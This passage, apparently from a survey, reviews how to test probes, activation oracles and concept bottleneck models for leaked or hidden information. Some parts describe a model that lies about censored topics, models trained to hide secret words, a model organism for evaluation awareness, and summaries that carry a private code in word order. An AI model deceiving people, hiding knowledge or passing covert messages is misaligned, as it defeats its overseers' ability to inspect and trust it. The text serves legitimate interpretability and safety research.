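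An answerer can also combine facts that the network keeps separate. Suppose the representation is the pair (D, L), where D is 1 if the door is open, L is 1 if the lamp is lit, and each is 0 otherwise. Asked "Do the door and lamp questions have the same answer?", an answerer can calculate 1 − D − L + 2DL, which is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", even if the network never compares the two.

A linear probe can't answer this question. It answers "yes" when w₁D + w₂L + b is above zero. To get both "yes" rooms right, w₁ + w₂ + b and b must be positive, so their sum, w₁ + w₂ + 2b, must be positive. To get both "no" rooms right, neither w₁ + b nor w₂ + b can be positive, so their sum can't be positive either. But that sum is also w₁ + w₂ + 2b, which is a contradiction. A probe with one more layer can answer the question, but its success shows only that the representation contains D and L.

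### Withholding or shuffling the activations

The simplest control is to ask the answerer the same questions without giving it any activations, as Das and colleagues did with their blind baseline. This measures how well the answerer does using only common answers, hints in the question and its own knowledge.

*Current activation oracles are hard to use* tests this with Qwen3, a Chinese model that has learned about politically sensitive events but refuses to discuss them or lies about them. Given activations, an oracle distinguished sensitive topics from ordinary ones every time. But the oracle had started as a copy of Qwen3, so it had the same information. It sometimes revealed more about Falun Gong and Tiananmen Square without activations than with them, apparently because its training had weakened the censorship.

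An oracle that has always received activations may behave oddly without them. Shuffling avoids this problem by giving the oracle a normal activation from the wrong input. The table shows what to expect in the toy room.

| Answerer | Open doors right | Closed doors right | Accuracy | Accuracy after shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "yes" | 900 of 900 | 0 of 100 | 90% | 90% |
| Rarely answers "no" | 900 of 900 | 20 of 100 | 92% | 88% |
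| Balanced | 828 of 900 | 92 of 100 | 92% | 77% |

The balanced answerer loses 15 points when activations are shuffled, so its success depends heavily on getting the activation from the right room and can't be explained by common answers alone. Shuffling doesn't rule out text inversion, because the right activation also carries the right text.

### Control tasks and the size of the probe

If researchers train an answerer on labelled examples, it may also memorise them. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this with random labels. They studied ELMo, an early language model that computes a representation for each word in a sentence, and trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from 45 categories. In the control task, they gave every distinct word a random category and kept it the same in every sentence. Grammar is no help with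 such labels, so a probe has to recognise each word and memorise its category. They define

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The probe with 1,000 hidden units learned the random labels almost perfectly, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about how ELMo represents grammar. Cutting it to 10 units made the random labels harder to memorise but barely reduced accuracy on the real task. Training on fewer sentences and penalising large weights could also raise selectivity. Dropout, a popular technique that randomly switches off parts of the probe during training, did not consistently raise it.

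Selectivity can change which layer looks better. With a linear probe, ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second gave higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on the first layer rely more on recognising individual words. Accuracy was still 96.3% when the layers that process context had never been trained, which shows that word identity alone can give high accuracy.

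Limiting the probe can make it less accurate. On a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, the most accurate probes had hidden layers even after Hewitt and Liang tuned them for selectivity. A linear probe may fail just because the information is in a form it cannot use.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object to restricting probes at all. They define the aim of probing as estimating mutual information, the amount that a representation R reveals about a property T:

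I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the property beforehand, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once we know the representation. An imperfect probe overestimates the remaining uncertainty, so it gives a lower bound on the information the representation carries about the property. A better probe gives a tighter bound, so on this view researchers should use the best one they can train, however large.

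This measure also accounts for base rates. A door that is open 90% of the time has an uncertainty of only 0.47 bits, compared with 1 bit for a door that is open half the time. In the example above, both answerers are 92% accurate, but the one that rarely says "no" provides about 0.07 bits of information about the door, while the balanced one provides about 0.24.

But Pimentel and colleagues show that a representation can't contain more information about a property than the original sentence. If every sentence gets a different representation, the two contain the same amount. A perfect probe would then measure a fact about the sentence and nothing about the network. They conclude that the field needs a better definition of how easy information is to extract.

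In the meantime, they compare the representation with a control function c, which removes some of its information, such as everything except the identity of the word:

gain = I(T; R) − I(T; c(R))

They measured a gain from BERT's representations for parts of speech in only five of eleven languages. For grammatical dependencies, they found a gain in every language, but BERT provided at most 12% more information than the control.

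A powerful probe is better for finding out whether information is present, and a restricted one for finding out whether it is easy to extract. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats high selectivity as evidence that the representation encodes a property, but measured selectivity depends on the choice of control. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that a prompted language model scored 74% on random part-of-speech labels, which would make it the least selective probe, although another test in the same study suggested the opposite. The study therefore questions whether success on random labels comes only from the probe. Even to memorise a random label, a probe has to identify the word, and it does so using information from the representation.

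Later researchers have designed control tasks to test for the shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will work when copied into another computation. Early activations work more often, so a probe could predict well from position alone. One control gives every activation at the same position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels within each position, which preserves each position's success rate. All 50 main probes beat the second control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for one model and 0.263 for another, so they detected something besides position.

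An oracle that has finished training can't memorise the labels of a new test, because it doesn't train on them. It can still answer using prior knowledge and its own reasoning, and control tasks don't measure either.

### Giving the answerer only the input

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested whether activations give an answerer any information that the input text does not. They used two open models with 8 billion parameters each, Llama 3.1 and Ministral. They questioned the models with a trained answerer of the kind Pan and colleagues introduced, and with Patchscopes, which inserts a single activation into a copy of the model with no additional training.

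The questions came from the same factual tests on which Pan and colleagues' answerer had beaten linear probes. They were about a country's currency, the country a food comes from, an athlete's position or sport, the company behind a product, and a star's constellation. For comparison, a plain copy of the model received the original text and the question but no activations. An answer counted as correct if the right word appeared in its first 20 tokens.

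| Model | Trained answerer | Patchscopes | Input text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Ministral | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.68 |

The trained answerer did no better on average than a model that read the text. Results varied by question. For Llama, the answerer did better on athletes' sports (0.84 against 0.76) but worse on the origins of foods (0.45 against 0.58). Patchscopes did poorly even though it was counted as correct if its answer at any layer was right.

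Li and colleagues then checked whether the activations contain enough of the text for inversion to work. They trained another model on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct text from Llama's activations at layer 15. A plain copy of Llama answered the questions from these reconstructions and averaged 0.64, the same as the trained answerer. These questions therefore can't rule out that the trained answerer reconstructs the text, though the result doesn't prove that it does.

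### Invented people

A fairer test needs facts that are missing from the text and unknown to the answerer. Li and colleagues devised such a test using invented people, and Karvonen and colleagues later adapted it. Each person has a country and five favourites, such as a food and a board game. The text used to record the activations includes the person's name but not these facts.

The data has three versions. In the original, each person's preferences fit stereotypes associated with their name. The shuffled version reassigns the preferences at random. In the fantasy version, the names and preferences are made up. The table gives Llama's average accuracy over the six kinds of question.

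| Method | Original | Shuffled | Fantasy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained answerer | 33% | 4% | 0% |
| Patchscopes | 23% | 12% | 0% |
| Input text only | 15% | 1% | 0% |

The 33% is not good evidence that the answerer reads the activations, because it apparently guesses from stereotypes about the names. Li and colleagues gave the answerer activations from a model that had learned the shuffled facts, which no longer fit those stereotypes. Its answers agreed better with the original facts than with the ones the model had learned.

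Another control gives the answerer activations from a different model that lacks the relevant knowledge. Li and colleagues trained answerers on a fantasy dataset, then gave them activations from an ordinary Llama that had not been trained on it. The trained answerer was still right 27% of the time on average, and Patchscopes was right 37% of the time. Each question had at most ten possible answers, so some of these correct answers were luck, but none could have come from facts the target model had learned. In a similar test where the target had learned the facts too, the averages were 24% and 35%, so adding the knowledge to the target brought no visible improvement.

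Researchers can also give the activations to an answerer built from a different model, whose knowledge may differ from the target's. When Li and colleagues trained Ministral to answer questions from Llama's activations, it averaged 0.08 on the factual tests, compared with 0.64 for a copy of Llama. But models arrange their activations differently, so Ministral may have scored low because it couldn't interpret Llama's. This control is informative only if the answerer can use the other model's activations at all.

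### What defenders can answer

Defenders of the method can object that the input-only control is too strong for common facts. The plain copy has the same weights as the target, so it can also answer that Italy uses the euro. We would expect it to tie with the trained answerer even if the trained answerer read "euro" from the activations. On this view, the factual tests can't show where the answers come from or that the method fails.

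The result on invented people is harder to dismiss, but Li and colleagues used answerers with only narrow training. In *Activation Oracles*, broadly trained oracles did better than untrained copies on a version of the shuffled test. The oracles' scores were still low, but the target models' own knowledge was brittle. The target models' accuracy fell to near chance when they were asked about the same facts in yes/no questions instead of open ones. Even a linear probe reached only 25% on Li and colleagues' related data. The activations over a name may therefore contain little for an oracle to find.

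The defenders' best evidence is the secret-word test, where text inversion can't help because the word isn't in the text. Without activations, the oracle's input is the same for all 20 secret words, so it could be right at most one time in 20.

Li and colleagues still see these methods as promising, and note that they tested only fairly small models. They suggest collecting inputs to which the target and the answerer would respond differently. If the target's activations make the answerer switch to the target's response, the answer probably comes from the target's knowledge.

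### Same words, different states

Researchers can also test for text inversion by keeping the words fixed while changing the model's situation. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, a model received 25 pairs of problems, each with one complete problem and one missing a key fact. For example, one problem gave a swimming pool's length and width, while its partner gave only the floor area. The researchers found 54 phrases, such as "That means we only need to", that appeared in the model's reasoning about both versions, and gave an oracle the activations over each phrase.

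The oracle gave the same verdict for both versions in 53 of 54 cases. It never identified the missing fact, and it reported missing information 59% of the time even when the problem was complete. The activations may not have contained the difference at those points, but the oracle's "yes" was unreliable.

The same researchers tested the oracle's explanations of why a model was about to backtrack in its reasoning. About 10% of the oracle's answers were correct and specific. After they removed cases that another language model could answer from the preceding text, about 5% remained. They also edited the earlier reasoning so that the model backtracked for a different reason but used the same words. When the oracle adjusted its answer correctly, its new explanation always contained a keyword from the text just before those words.

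Other results are more encouraging. On 15 multiple-choice questions about changes of mind, the oracle got 66% right and a model that saw only the text got 47%, a difference of about three questions. In another test, the researchers pushed a model's activations slightly towards the concept of a pirate. The push was too weak to change the text noticeably, and a language model that read the text found nothing unusual. The oracle still detected the change, which text inversion can't explain.

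A single word in the prompt can also reveal the answer. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* describes a model trained to print a special symbol when it recognises that it is being tested. In one benchmark, the prompts began with either "Answer" or "Make", and the first word predicted whether the symbol appeared, with an AUROC of 0.973. An answerer could score almost perfectly on that benchmark by recovering only the first word.

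### When "no" means the answerer failed

The opposite mistake is to conclude that a fact is absent from a representation because an oracle did not report it. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, trained copies of Qwen3-8B to give hints about a secret word (leaf, moon, wave, flag or book) without naming it. They trained oracles on these models' activations, expecting each oracle to specialise in its own model.

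The oracles all started from the original Qwen3-8B, so they did not inherit the instruction to keep a secret. They used the same training questions and differed only in which model supplied their training activations. The table shows the results for models trained only on the hinting game.

| Source of the oracle's training activations | Exact word | Word or close associate |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 94% | 99% |
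| Model with a different secret | 71% | 86% |
| Model with the same secret | 35% | 51% |

The oracle trained on the "leaf" model gave "leaf" a lower probability than it gave most other secret words when those were correct. When Bersia and Gaintseva trained a model to hide both "leaf" and "moon", the "leaf" oracle found "moon" much more easily than "leaf", and the "moon" oracle did the reverse. A plausible explanation is that the oracle learned to ignore traces of the secret because they were present whatever the training question was.

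The missing word was still somewhere inside the oracle. A probe on one of its late layers identified it far more often than the 20% expected by chance, but the probe might have recognised which model the activations came from, not the word itself. Better evidence comes from removing the oracle's training changes from layers 18 to 23. This made the correct word more probable again, so the information must have survived up to those layers.

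The high scores in this study are partly due to some of the activations coming from replies full of hints, though the original model's oracle also did well when the replies contained no hints. The effect was weaker for models trained to refuse all questions about their secret, and the study covers only one base model and five words. Even so, a "no" from an oracle is hard to interpret unless that oracle has already found similar facts in similar activations.

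### How confident should we be in an answer?

A reliable confidence score would help users decide which answers to check. Torrielli and two co-authors compared five ways of getting such a score from four oracles, using 20 secret words and 6,000 questions per oracle.

They measured calibration, or how well confidence matches accuracy. A confidence score is well calibrated if, for example, answers with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. To calculate the expected calibration error, they divided answers into ten groups by confidence and averaged the gaps between each group's average confidence and its accuracy, weighted by group size. They used AUROC to measure whether correct answers tend to get higher confidence than incorrect ones. These are the results for Qwen3-8B.

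| Source of the confidence score | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the written answer | 0.414 | 0.255 | 0.840 |
| Agreement among 20 sampled answers | 0.402 | 0.057 | 0.829 |
| Number written by the oracle | 0.414 | 0.582 | 0.516 |
| Probability of the label "very high" | 0.414 | 0.425 | 0.812 |
| Forced choice among 20 words | 0.646 | 0.078 | 0.940 |

The confidence score that an oracle writes is useless on all four. One oracle, based on Gemma 2, wrote "100" almost every time but was right in only 21.7% of cases, a calibration error of about 0.78. Agreement among repeated answers is a much better measure of confidence, and five secret words with known answers are enough to tune it.

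The study also used two scores that penalize confident mistakes, the Brier score and negative log likelihood. Lower is better for both. On Qwen3-8B, forced choice had a Brier score of 0.100 and a negative log likelihood of 0.324, compared with 0.163 and 0.498 for agreement among samples.

Forced choice compares the probabilities the oracle gives to the 20 candidate words, regardless of what it would write. It was the most accurate method for every oracle, and more than doubled accuracy for two of them. In free text, generic words such as "secret" and "password" compete with the right answer. When the written answer contained none of the 20 words, forced choice found the right one in a third to a half of cases.

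An investigator who doesn't know what a model is hiding can't supply such a list, and can only use the other scores to decide what to check first. Accuracy can also depend on the layer. For one oracle, it was 41% with activations from three-quarters of the way through the target network, but only 6% with activations from halfway. The user can't tell from any of these scores whether activations from a different layer would have led to a different answer.

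### Wording and order

Averaging over both orders of the options, as the researchers behind *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* did when they asked whether a model believed it was "in evaluation or in deployment", can reverse an oracle's answer. Suppose an oracle's score for "evaluation" is s plus a bonus b when that option comes last, and s minus b when it comes first. The average is

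½ × [(s + b) + (s − b)] = s

If s is 0.5 and b is 2, the scores are 2.5 and −1.5. The oracle picks "evaluation" with one order and "deployment" with the other, while the average score of 0.5 leans slightly towards "evaluation". A user who tried only one order would see a confident answer that mostly reflected the position of the options.

Averaging doesn't remove a preference for the word "evaluation", which appears in both versions. A control without activations or with shuffled ones can reveal that preference. For yes/no questions, users can also ask the opposite. If an oracle answers "yes" to both "Is the door open?" and "Is the door closed?", its answers contain no information about the door.

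A constant preference for one position changes the oracle's answers but not its AUROC, because it shifts every case's score by the same amount. The best result in this study came from a single order, with "deployment" first, and had a median AUROC of 0.632 across four benchmarks. The researchers had chosen this version from 18 combinations of layer, wording and order, and the best of many attempts will look good partly by luck. A copy of the model without oracle training scored 0.362 with the same version and 0.580 with its own best version of the 18, so the oracle's training had added little.

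## Does the representation hold only what the questions ask about?

Even perfect answers don't show that a representation contains nothing else. We should expect a finished network to hold more than the answers, because nobody trained it to discard whatever the questions leave out. Extra information is a bigger problem when a designer builds a representation out of answers and tells users that it contains only those answers.

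Even a single answer can encode information that its question doesn't ask about. In the toy room, the door is open half the time and the box is full half the time, independently of each other. The representation is one number, the model's score for "Is the door open?", and any score above 0.5 counts as "yes".

| Room | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Door open, box full | 0.9 | Yes |
| Door open, box empty | 0.8 | Yes |
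| Door closed, box full | 0.1 | No |
| Door closed, box empty | 0.2 | No |

All four answers are right. But the score is 0.4 away from 0.5 when the box is full and 0.3 away when it is empty, so anyone who knows this pattern can also tell whether the box is full. The score carries two bits of information, one about the door and one about the box. A user would probably mistake the difference between 0.9 and 0.8 for a difference in confidence.

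Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, add a second requirement to sufficiency: a representation should also be minimal, keeping nothing beyond what the question needs. Minimality means that

I(Z; X | C) = 0

where Z is the representation, X the input and C the true answer. Once we know the true answer, a minimal representation adds nothing about the input. The door score is sufficient for the door question, but it is not minimal, because it adds one bit about the box. That extra bit is leakage.

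### Concept bottleneck models

Much of the research on leakage concerns concept bottleneck models, which first predict named concepts and then predict their output from those concepts. In an example from *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), a network looks at an X-ray, predicts concepts such as "bone spurs", and uses only those predictions to grade the patient's arthritis:

ĉ = g(x), ŷ = f(ĉ)

Here x is the X-ray, ĉ the predicted concepts and ŷ the predicted grade. Each concept amounts to a fixed question, such as "Are there bone spurs?" The two parts can learn in three ways:

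- In independent training, g learns to predict the concepts, and f learns to predict the output from the true concepts.
- In sequential training, g learns first, and f then learns from g's predictions.
- In joint training, both learn together by minimising the error in the output plus λ times the error in the concepts.

Within a year, two groups showed that the concepts could carry much more information than their names suggest. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) trained models to grade knee X-rays using only one of ten medical concepts at a time. Predicting the grade from a single concept's true value gave an average error between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept, while jointly trained models had errors between 0.44 and 0.50. For the tenth concept, the error was 0.80 with the true value and 0.44 with joint training. A joint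 model with all ten concepts had an error of 0.42, so the tenth concept's learned score predicted the grade almost as well as ten scores did.

Joint training rewards a network for adding useful extra information to a concept's score, so separate training seemed like a remedy. Margeloiu and colleagues found that the two kinds of separately trained models, independent and sequential, did about as well as the true concept, although sequential models beat it by up to 0.09 for some concepts.

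Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues then showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) that sequential training can leak too. Their task was to classify handwritten digits as odd or even using only the concepts "is 4" and "is 5". They removed all fours and fives from the data, so the correct answer to both questions was always "no" and could not help predict whether a digit was odd or even. A second network trained on the concept scores was still right 69% of the time.

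The first network was trained without the odd/even labels, so its training did not reward encoding them. But a score depends on how far an image lies from the network's dividing line between "yes" and "no", and that distance varies with the shape of the digit. The "is 4" score had a correlation of −0.72 with an image's position along the main direction in which the images differ, and that position alone predicts odd or even with 86% accuracy.

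### Two kinds of leakage

Later work distinguishes task leakage from inter-concept leakage. Task leakage occurs when a predicted concept carries more information about the label (the output the model should predict) than the true concept does. In inter-concept leakage, the extra information is about another concept. If the toy model's task is to predict whether the box is full, the door score has one bit of task leakage. If "box full" is another concept on the list, the same bit is inter-concept leakage.

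Mahinpei and colleagues produced both in an artificial task with three independent yes/no concepts, where the label is "yes" if at least two of them are true. They gave a jointly trained model only two of the concepts. The true values of those two predict the label with an AUROC of 0.875, but the model reached 0.999. Each of its two concept scores also predicted the missing third concept, with an AUROC of about 0.75.

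Giving the model an extra, unlabelled entry for the missing concept did not solve the problem, because the entry did not reliably encode that concept and sometimes held information about the other two. Removing correlations between entries was not enough either, as the toy score shows. The score averages 0.5 whether the box is full or empty, so it has zero correlation with the box's state, yet it completely determines that state.

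### Comparing predicted concepts with true ones

The simplest measure of leakage asks whether a model does better than its concepts should allow. Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, define it as

surplus accuracy = max(0, model's accuracy − best possible accuracy from the true concepts)

One test used pictures of clothing and eight broad concepts, such as "tops" and "shoes". T-shirts, pullovers and shirts are all tops, so the concepts don't distinguish them, and a classifier that learned from the true concepts was right only 60% of the time. A standard concept bottleneck model was right 91% of the time. The extra 31 points must have come from something besides the true meaning of the concepts.

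This measure is easy to understand but can only detect leakage that raises accuracy above the limit. For bird photographs with 112 concepts, the true concepts identify the species perfectly, so the surplus is zero however much the scores leak. If a model predicts concepts poorly, leakage might also raise its accuracy on the clothing task from 40% to 58% without producing any surplus. Since nobody knows the best possible predictor, Kalampalikis and colleagues used a linear classifier in its place, which may set the limit too low.

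### Measuring the extra information

Measures based on mutual information can find leakage below that limit. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, score the task leakage of concept i as

task leakage = max(0, I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)) ÷ H(y)

where cᵢ is the true concept, ĉᵢ the predicted one and y the label. Dividing by H(y), the uncertainty about the label, gives a number from 0 to 1. Their score for inter-concept leakage makes a similar comparison between pairs of concepts:

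inter-concept leakage = max(0, I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ) ÷ √(H(ĉᵢ)H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ) ÷ √(H(cᵢ)H(cⱼ)))

They then average each score over the concepts.

Accuracy is a poor measure of leakage. Parisini and colleagues trained two models on pictures of simple shapes, with different values of λ. Both predicted every concept and label correctly, but their leakage scores differed. When the researchers replaced the predicted concepts with the true ones, the first model was still always right, while the second model's accuracy fell by 67 percentage points because it had relied on extra information in its concept scores.

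Across eight datasets, task leakage correlated with the accuracy lost in such replacements, with coefficients between 0.49 and 0.84. Both scores were close to zero for independently trained models with binary concepts. The older Oracle Impurity Score was as high for those models as for models with substantial leakage. The new scores also helped identify causes of leakage, which rose when training put little weight on the concepts, when the list of concepts was incomplete, and when the second part of the model was too simple for the task.

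These scores are computed for one concept or one pair at a time, so they can miss information spread over several. Suppose the door score hints at whether the walls are blue, and the lamp score hints at whether "the walls are blue" and "the box is full" have the same answer. If the walls are blue half the time, neither hint alone gives any information about the box, but together they do. The subtraction can also hide leakage when a noisy score loses as much information about its own concept as it gains from elsewhere. The method for estimating information becomes biased for long vectors, so Parisini and colleagues could not use it to compare vectors with true concepts.

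Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, consider all the concepts at once:

leakage = I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

To estimate it, they train one classifier to predict the label from the true concepts and another to predict it from the true and predicted concepts together. The leakage is how much adding the predicted concepts reduces uncertainty about the label. This measure would catch the hints about the box in the last example. Unlike the formula for task leakage, it would also exclude information about the label that the true concepts already provide. For example, if the task is to report the lamp, and "lamp on" is one of the concepts, a door score that also encodes the lamp has task leakage but zero leakage by this measure, because the true concepts already determine the label.

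Makonnen and colleagues tested this measure mainly on artificial data in which they controlled the amount of leakage. The estimates generally fell when the researchers reduced the leakage, but the size of the fall depended on the classifier, and a few estimates were negative even though the quantity being estimated cannot be. The measure is therefore better for comparing similar models than for certifying that a model has no leakage.

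### Starting from the least relevant concepts

Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, use the concepts that should help least. They rank all k concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the label, weakest first. For each number ℓ from 1 to k, they train two linear classifiers on the first ℓ concepts, one with predicted values and one with true values, and calculate

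gap(ℓ) = F₁ from predicted concepts − F₁ from true concepts

F₁ measures accuracy by combining precision and recall. The leakage score is the average of the gaps, with negative gaps counted as zero, divided by one minus the average F₁ from true concepts. The division keeps the score from exceeding 1.

Standard concept bottleneck models scored 0.18 on simple shapes, 0.10 on birds and 0.41 on photographs of celebrities. The task on the celebrity photographs was to predict the gender label from 39 other attributes, and most of the leakage there came from a few concepts, such as "big lips" and "bald".

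Debole and colleagues also tested models that learn their concepts from another AI system instead of from people. To train one, they asked LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures, whether each attribute was present in each training photograph. That model scored 0.99 on the celebrity photographs but only 0.02 on birds. LLaVA's answers about the celebrities often disagreed with the human labels, so the model may have learned a different meaning for each concept rather than encoding extra information. The effect is similar for someone reading the answers, because an entry named "wearing a necktie" represents something other than whether the person is wearing one.

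This measure can miss information in the representation because it uses linear classifiers. With the toy score, a linear classifier can only choose a cut-off, and no cut-off separates a full box (0.9 and 0.1) from an empty one (0.8 and 0.2). The best cut-off is right in three of the four rooms, while a more flexible classifier is right in all four.

All of these task-based measures also depend on the chosen label. If the toy model's task is to report the lamp, the door score doesn't help, so the measures show no task leakage even though the score still reveals the box. Someone worried about privacy, or about what a later user might extract, needs to test for the box directly.

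Almudévar and colleagues ran tests of this kind. They chose facts missing from the concept list and measured how much of the uncertainty about each one the representation removed, beyond what the true concepts removed. In pictures of simple shapes, a standard concept bottleneck model removed 21% of the uncertainty about the camera's orientation, which was irrelevant to its task. This approach requires labels for every fact it checks, so it can't rule out leakage about a fact that nobody thought of.

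### Removing leakage, and what it costs

The most direct remedy is to round every score to 0 or 1. In the toy room, 0.9 and 0.8 both become 1, which removes the information about the box. A binary answer that is always right can't contain anything beyond its meaning, but real answers are sometimes wrong, and the pattern of mistakes can still carry other information.

A long list of correct binary answers can also identify an input quite precisely. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes/no concepts, each made by dividing the images at random, captured a surprising amount about the data. Unlike in the toy score, the information here is in the true answers themselves, so a designer can't judge what a set of answers reveals by reading the questions one at a time.

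Rounding concept scores to binary answers removes useful uncertainty along with leakage. In *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models*, Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022) built a dataset in which uncertainty about the concept helps predict the label. Accuracy was 99.7% with scores and 51.9% with binary answers. They recovered most of the difference by running the network many times with random parts switched off, rounding each answer, and using the share of "yes" answers as the new score. This method reached 95.2%, and it stayed at chance on a dataset where any accuracy above chance had to come from leakage. On a third dataset, where uncertainty was a weaker clue, it reached only 59.5%, so it doesn't always preserve useful uncertainty.

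In independent training, the second part of the model learns only from true concepts, so it never learns to interpret the difference between a score of 0.9 and one of 0.8. This stops the model from learning to exploit the leakage but leaves it in the scores, where someone else's answerer could find it. With all ten concepts, Margeloiu and colleagues measured an error of 0.44 for independent training and 0.42 for joint training, so independent training can add little error when the concepts cover most of what matters.

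Kalampalikis and colleagues restricted which concepts each output could use, so that "T-shirt", for example, depended only on "tops". The surplus disappeared, but accuracy on the clothing task fell from 91% to 57%.

Almudévar and colleagues make minimality part of the training objective. For each yes/no concept, they choose a fixed target, 3 for "yes" and −3 for "no", and add a penalty proportional to

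(entry − target for the true answer)²

The penalty pulls all inputs with the same true answer towards the same number, whatever else is in the picture. Random noise added to the entries also makes small differences harder to use. The table compares standard models with models under the strongest penalty. "Leftover" is the percentage by which the representation reduces uncertainty about task-related facts missing from the concept list.

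| Pictures | Leftover, standard | Leftover, penalty | Task accuracy, standard | Task accuracy, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D, simple objects | 28.1 | 0.0 | 99.9 | 24.9 |
| Shapes3D, rendered shapes | 18.1 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 30.1 |
| CIFAR-10, everyday photographs | 18.5 | 17.6 | 73.8 | 70.5 |
| CUB, birds | 3.8 | 2.4 | 77.6 | 73.5 |
| AwA2, animals | 1.4 | 0.7 | 91.1 | 88.7 |

On the first two datasets, the penalty removes all the measured leakage, and accuracy collapses because the listed concepts contain little information about the task. Models that predict from rounded concepts do about as badly on these datasets, with 24% and 30% accuracy. On everyday photographs, the penalty lowers accuracy by three points and leaves nearly all the leakage in place.

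On Shapes3D, a weaker penalty cut the leakage score from 18.1% to 2.5%, and accuracy stayed at 100%. A slightly stronger penalty cut the score to 0.2%, but accuracy fell to 32%. A small amount of leakage can therefore support nearly all of a model's performance, so a low leakage score does not show that the leakage is unimportant.

### The case for keeping some leakage

In June 2026, Espinosa Zarlenga argued in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake. Concept lists are almost always incomplete, because labels are expensive and nobody can foresee every concept a task will need. A model without leakage then has to be inaccurate, so few people will use it.

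Espinosa Zarlenga proposes aiming for "benign" leakage. Each concept keeps a part of the representation that carries its meaning, and a separate remainder R holds whatever else the task needs. This requires two conditions:

- The remainder supplies what the concepts lack: I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C).
- What a concept contributes to predicting the label stays in that concept's own part, so that someone can change the concept without disturbing the remainder.

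To encourage this, training also penalizes the error that the model makes on its task when every concept is set to its true value. The model then has to take information about the concepts from their own entries, which leaves the remainder free to hold other information.

In the main example, models identify 200 species of bird using 22 of the 112 available concepts. One model had 22 concept entries and 500 unlabelled ones, while an independently trained model had only the 22 concepts. The first identified the species correctly 73.3% of the time and the second 47.6%, though they predicted the concepts about equally well. Both chose a species using a weighted sum, so Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five largest weights for each species. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same, about as many as for two independent models trained from different random starts. Without the added training term,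 only 2.0 were the same.

The accuracy gain is strong evidence that banning leakage can greatly reduce accuracy. The comparison of weights is weaker evidence that the two models make predictions in similar ways. The unlabelled entries could dominate a prediction without any of them appearing in the top five, because 500 weights of 0.05 add up to 25, while five weights of 1 add up to 5. The 26-point gain suggests these entries matter a great deal.

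Espinosa Zarlenga also argues that claims about lost interpretability can't be tested until someone defines interpretability. But the claim that a representation holds nothing else relevant is specific enough to test. A representation with benign leakage fails that test by design, because the first condition requires the remainder to hold everything else relevant to the task. The defence therefore amounts to arguing that users should give up this claim to gain accuracy.

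Whether that is a good trade depends on what users need to know. Parisini and colleagues describe a model that recommends cancer treatment from concepts such as tumour grade, which a doctor can see in a biopsy. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which those concepts don't show. If that information is mixed into the score for tumour grade, the doctor will misread the score and may do harm by correcting it. If it is kept in a separate remainder, the doctor can trust the score and knows that something else influenced the recommendation, but not what it was.

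A separate remainder is therefore better for inspection than leakage inside the answers, if the separation works. Espinosa Zarlenga says optimising for the separation directly is probably intractable, and expects it to emerge because networks tend to learn simple solutions. The paper accepts as legitimate the concern that leaked information may include misleading shortcuts that fail on new kinds of data, and does not try to disprove it.

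Designers can at least report how much a model relies on the remainder. Kalampalikis and colleagues give their model a similar side channel and switch it off at random during training, which encourages the model to use the concepts first. They then calculate the concepts' share of the model's total predictive power. With the side channel, accuracy on the clothing task rose from 57% to 92%, about the same as an opaque network's.

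### Leakage in a written summary

A text summary can also hold more than the answers to its questions. If the summary of a room mentions that the box is full, any reader can see this, even if no question asks about the box. Information in the choice between equivalent wordings is harder to detect. An encoder could write "The door is open and the lamp is on" when the box is full, and "The lamp is on and the door is open" when it is empty. Both sentences are true and neither mentions the box, but a reader trained together with the encoder could learn what the order means.

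When a writer and reader train together, they can develop a private code in which, for example, a sentence about a cosy room means that a lamp is lit. An outside reader can't answer the intended questions from such a summary, which reveals the code. The same test does not reveal the extra information here, because the outside reader answers all the intended questions correctly.

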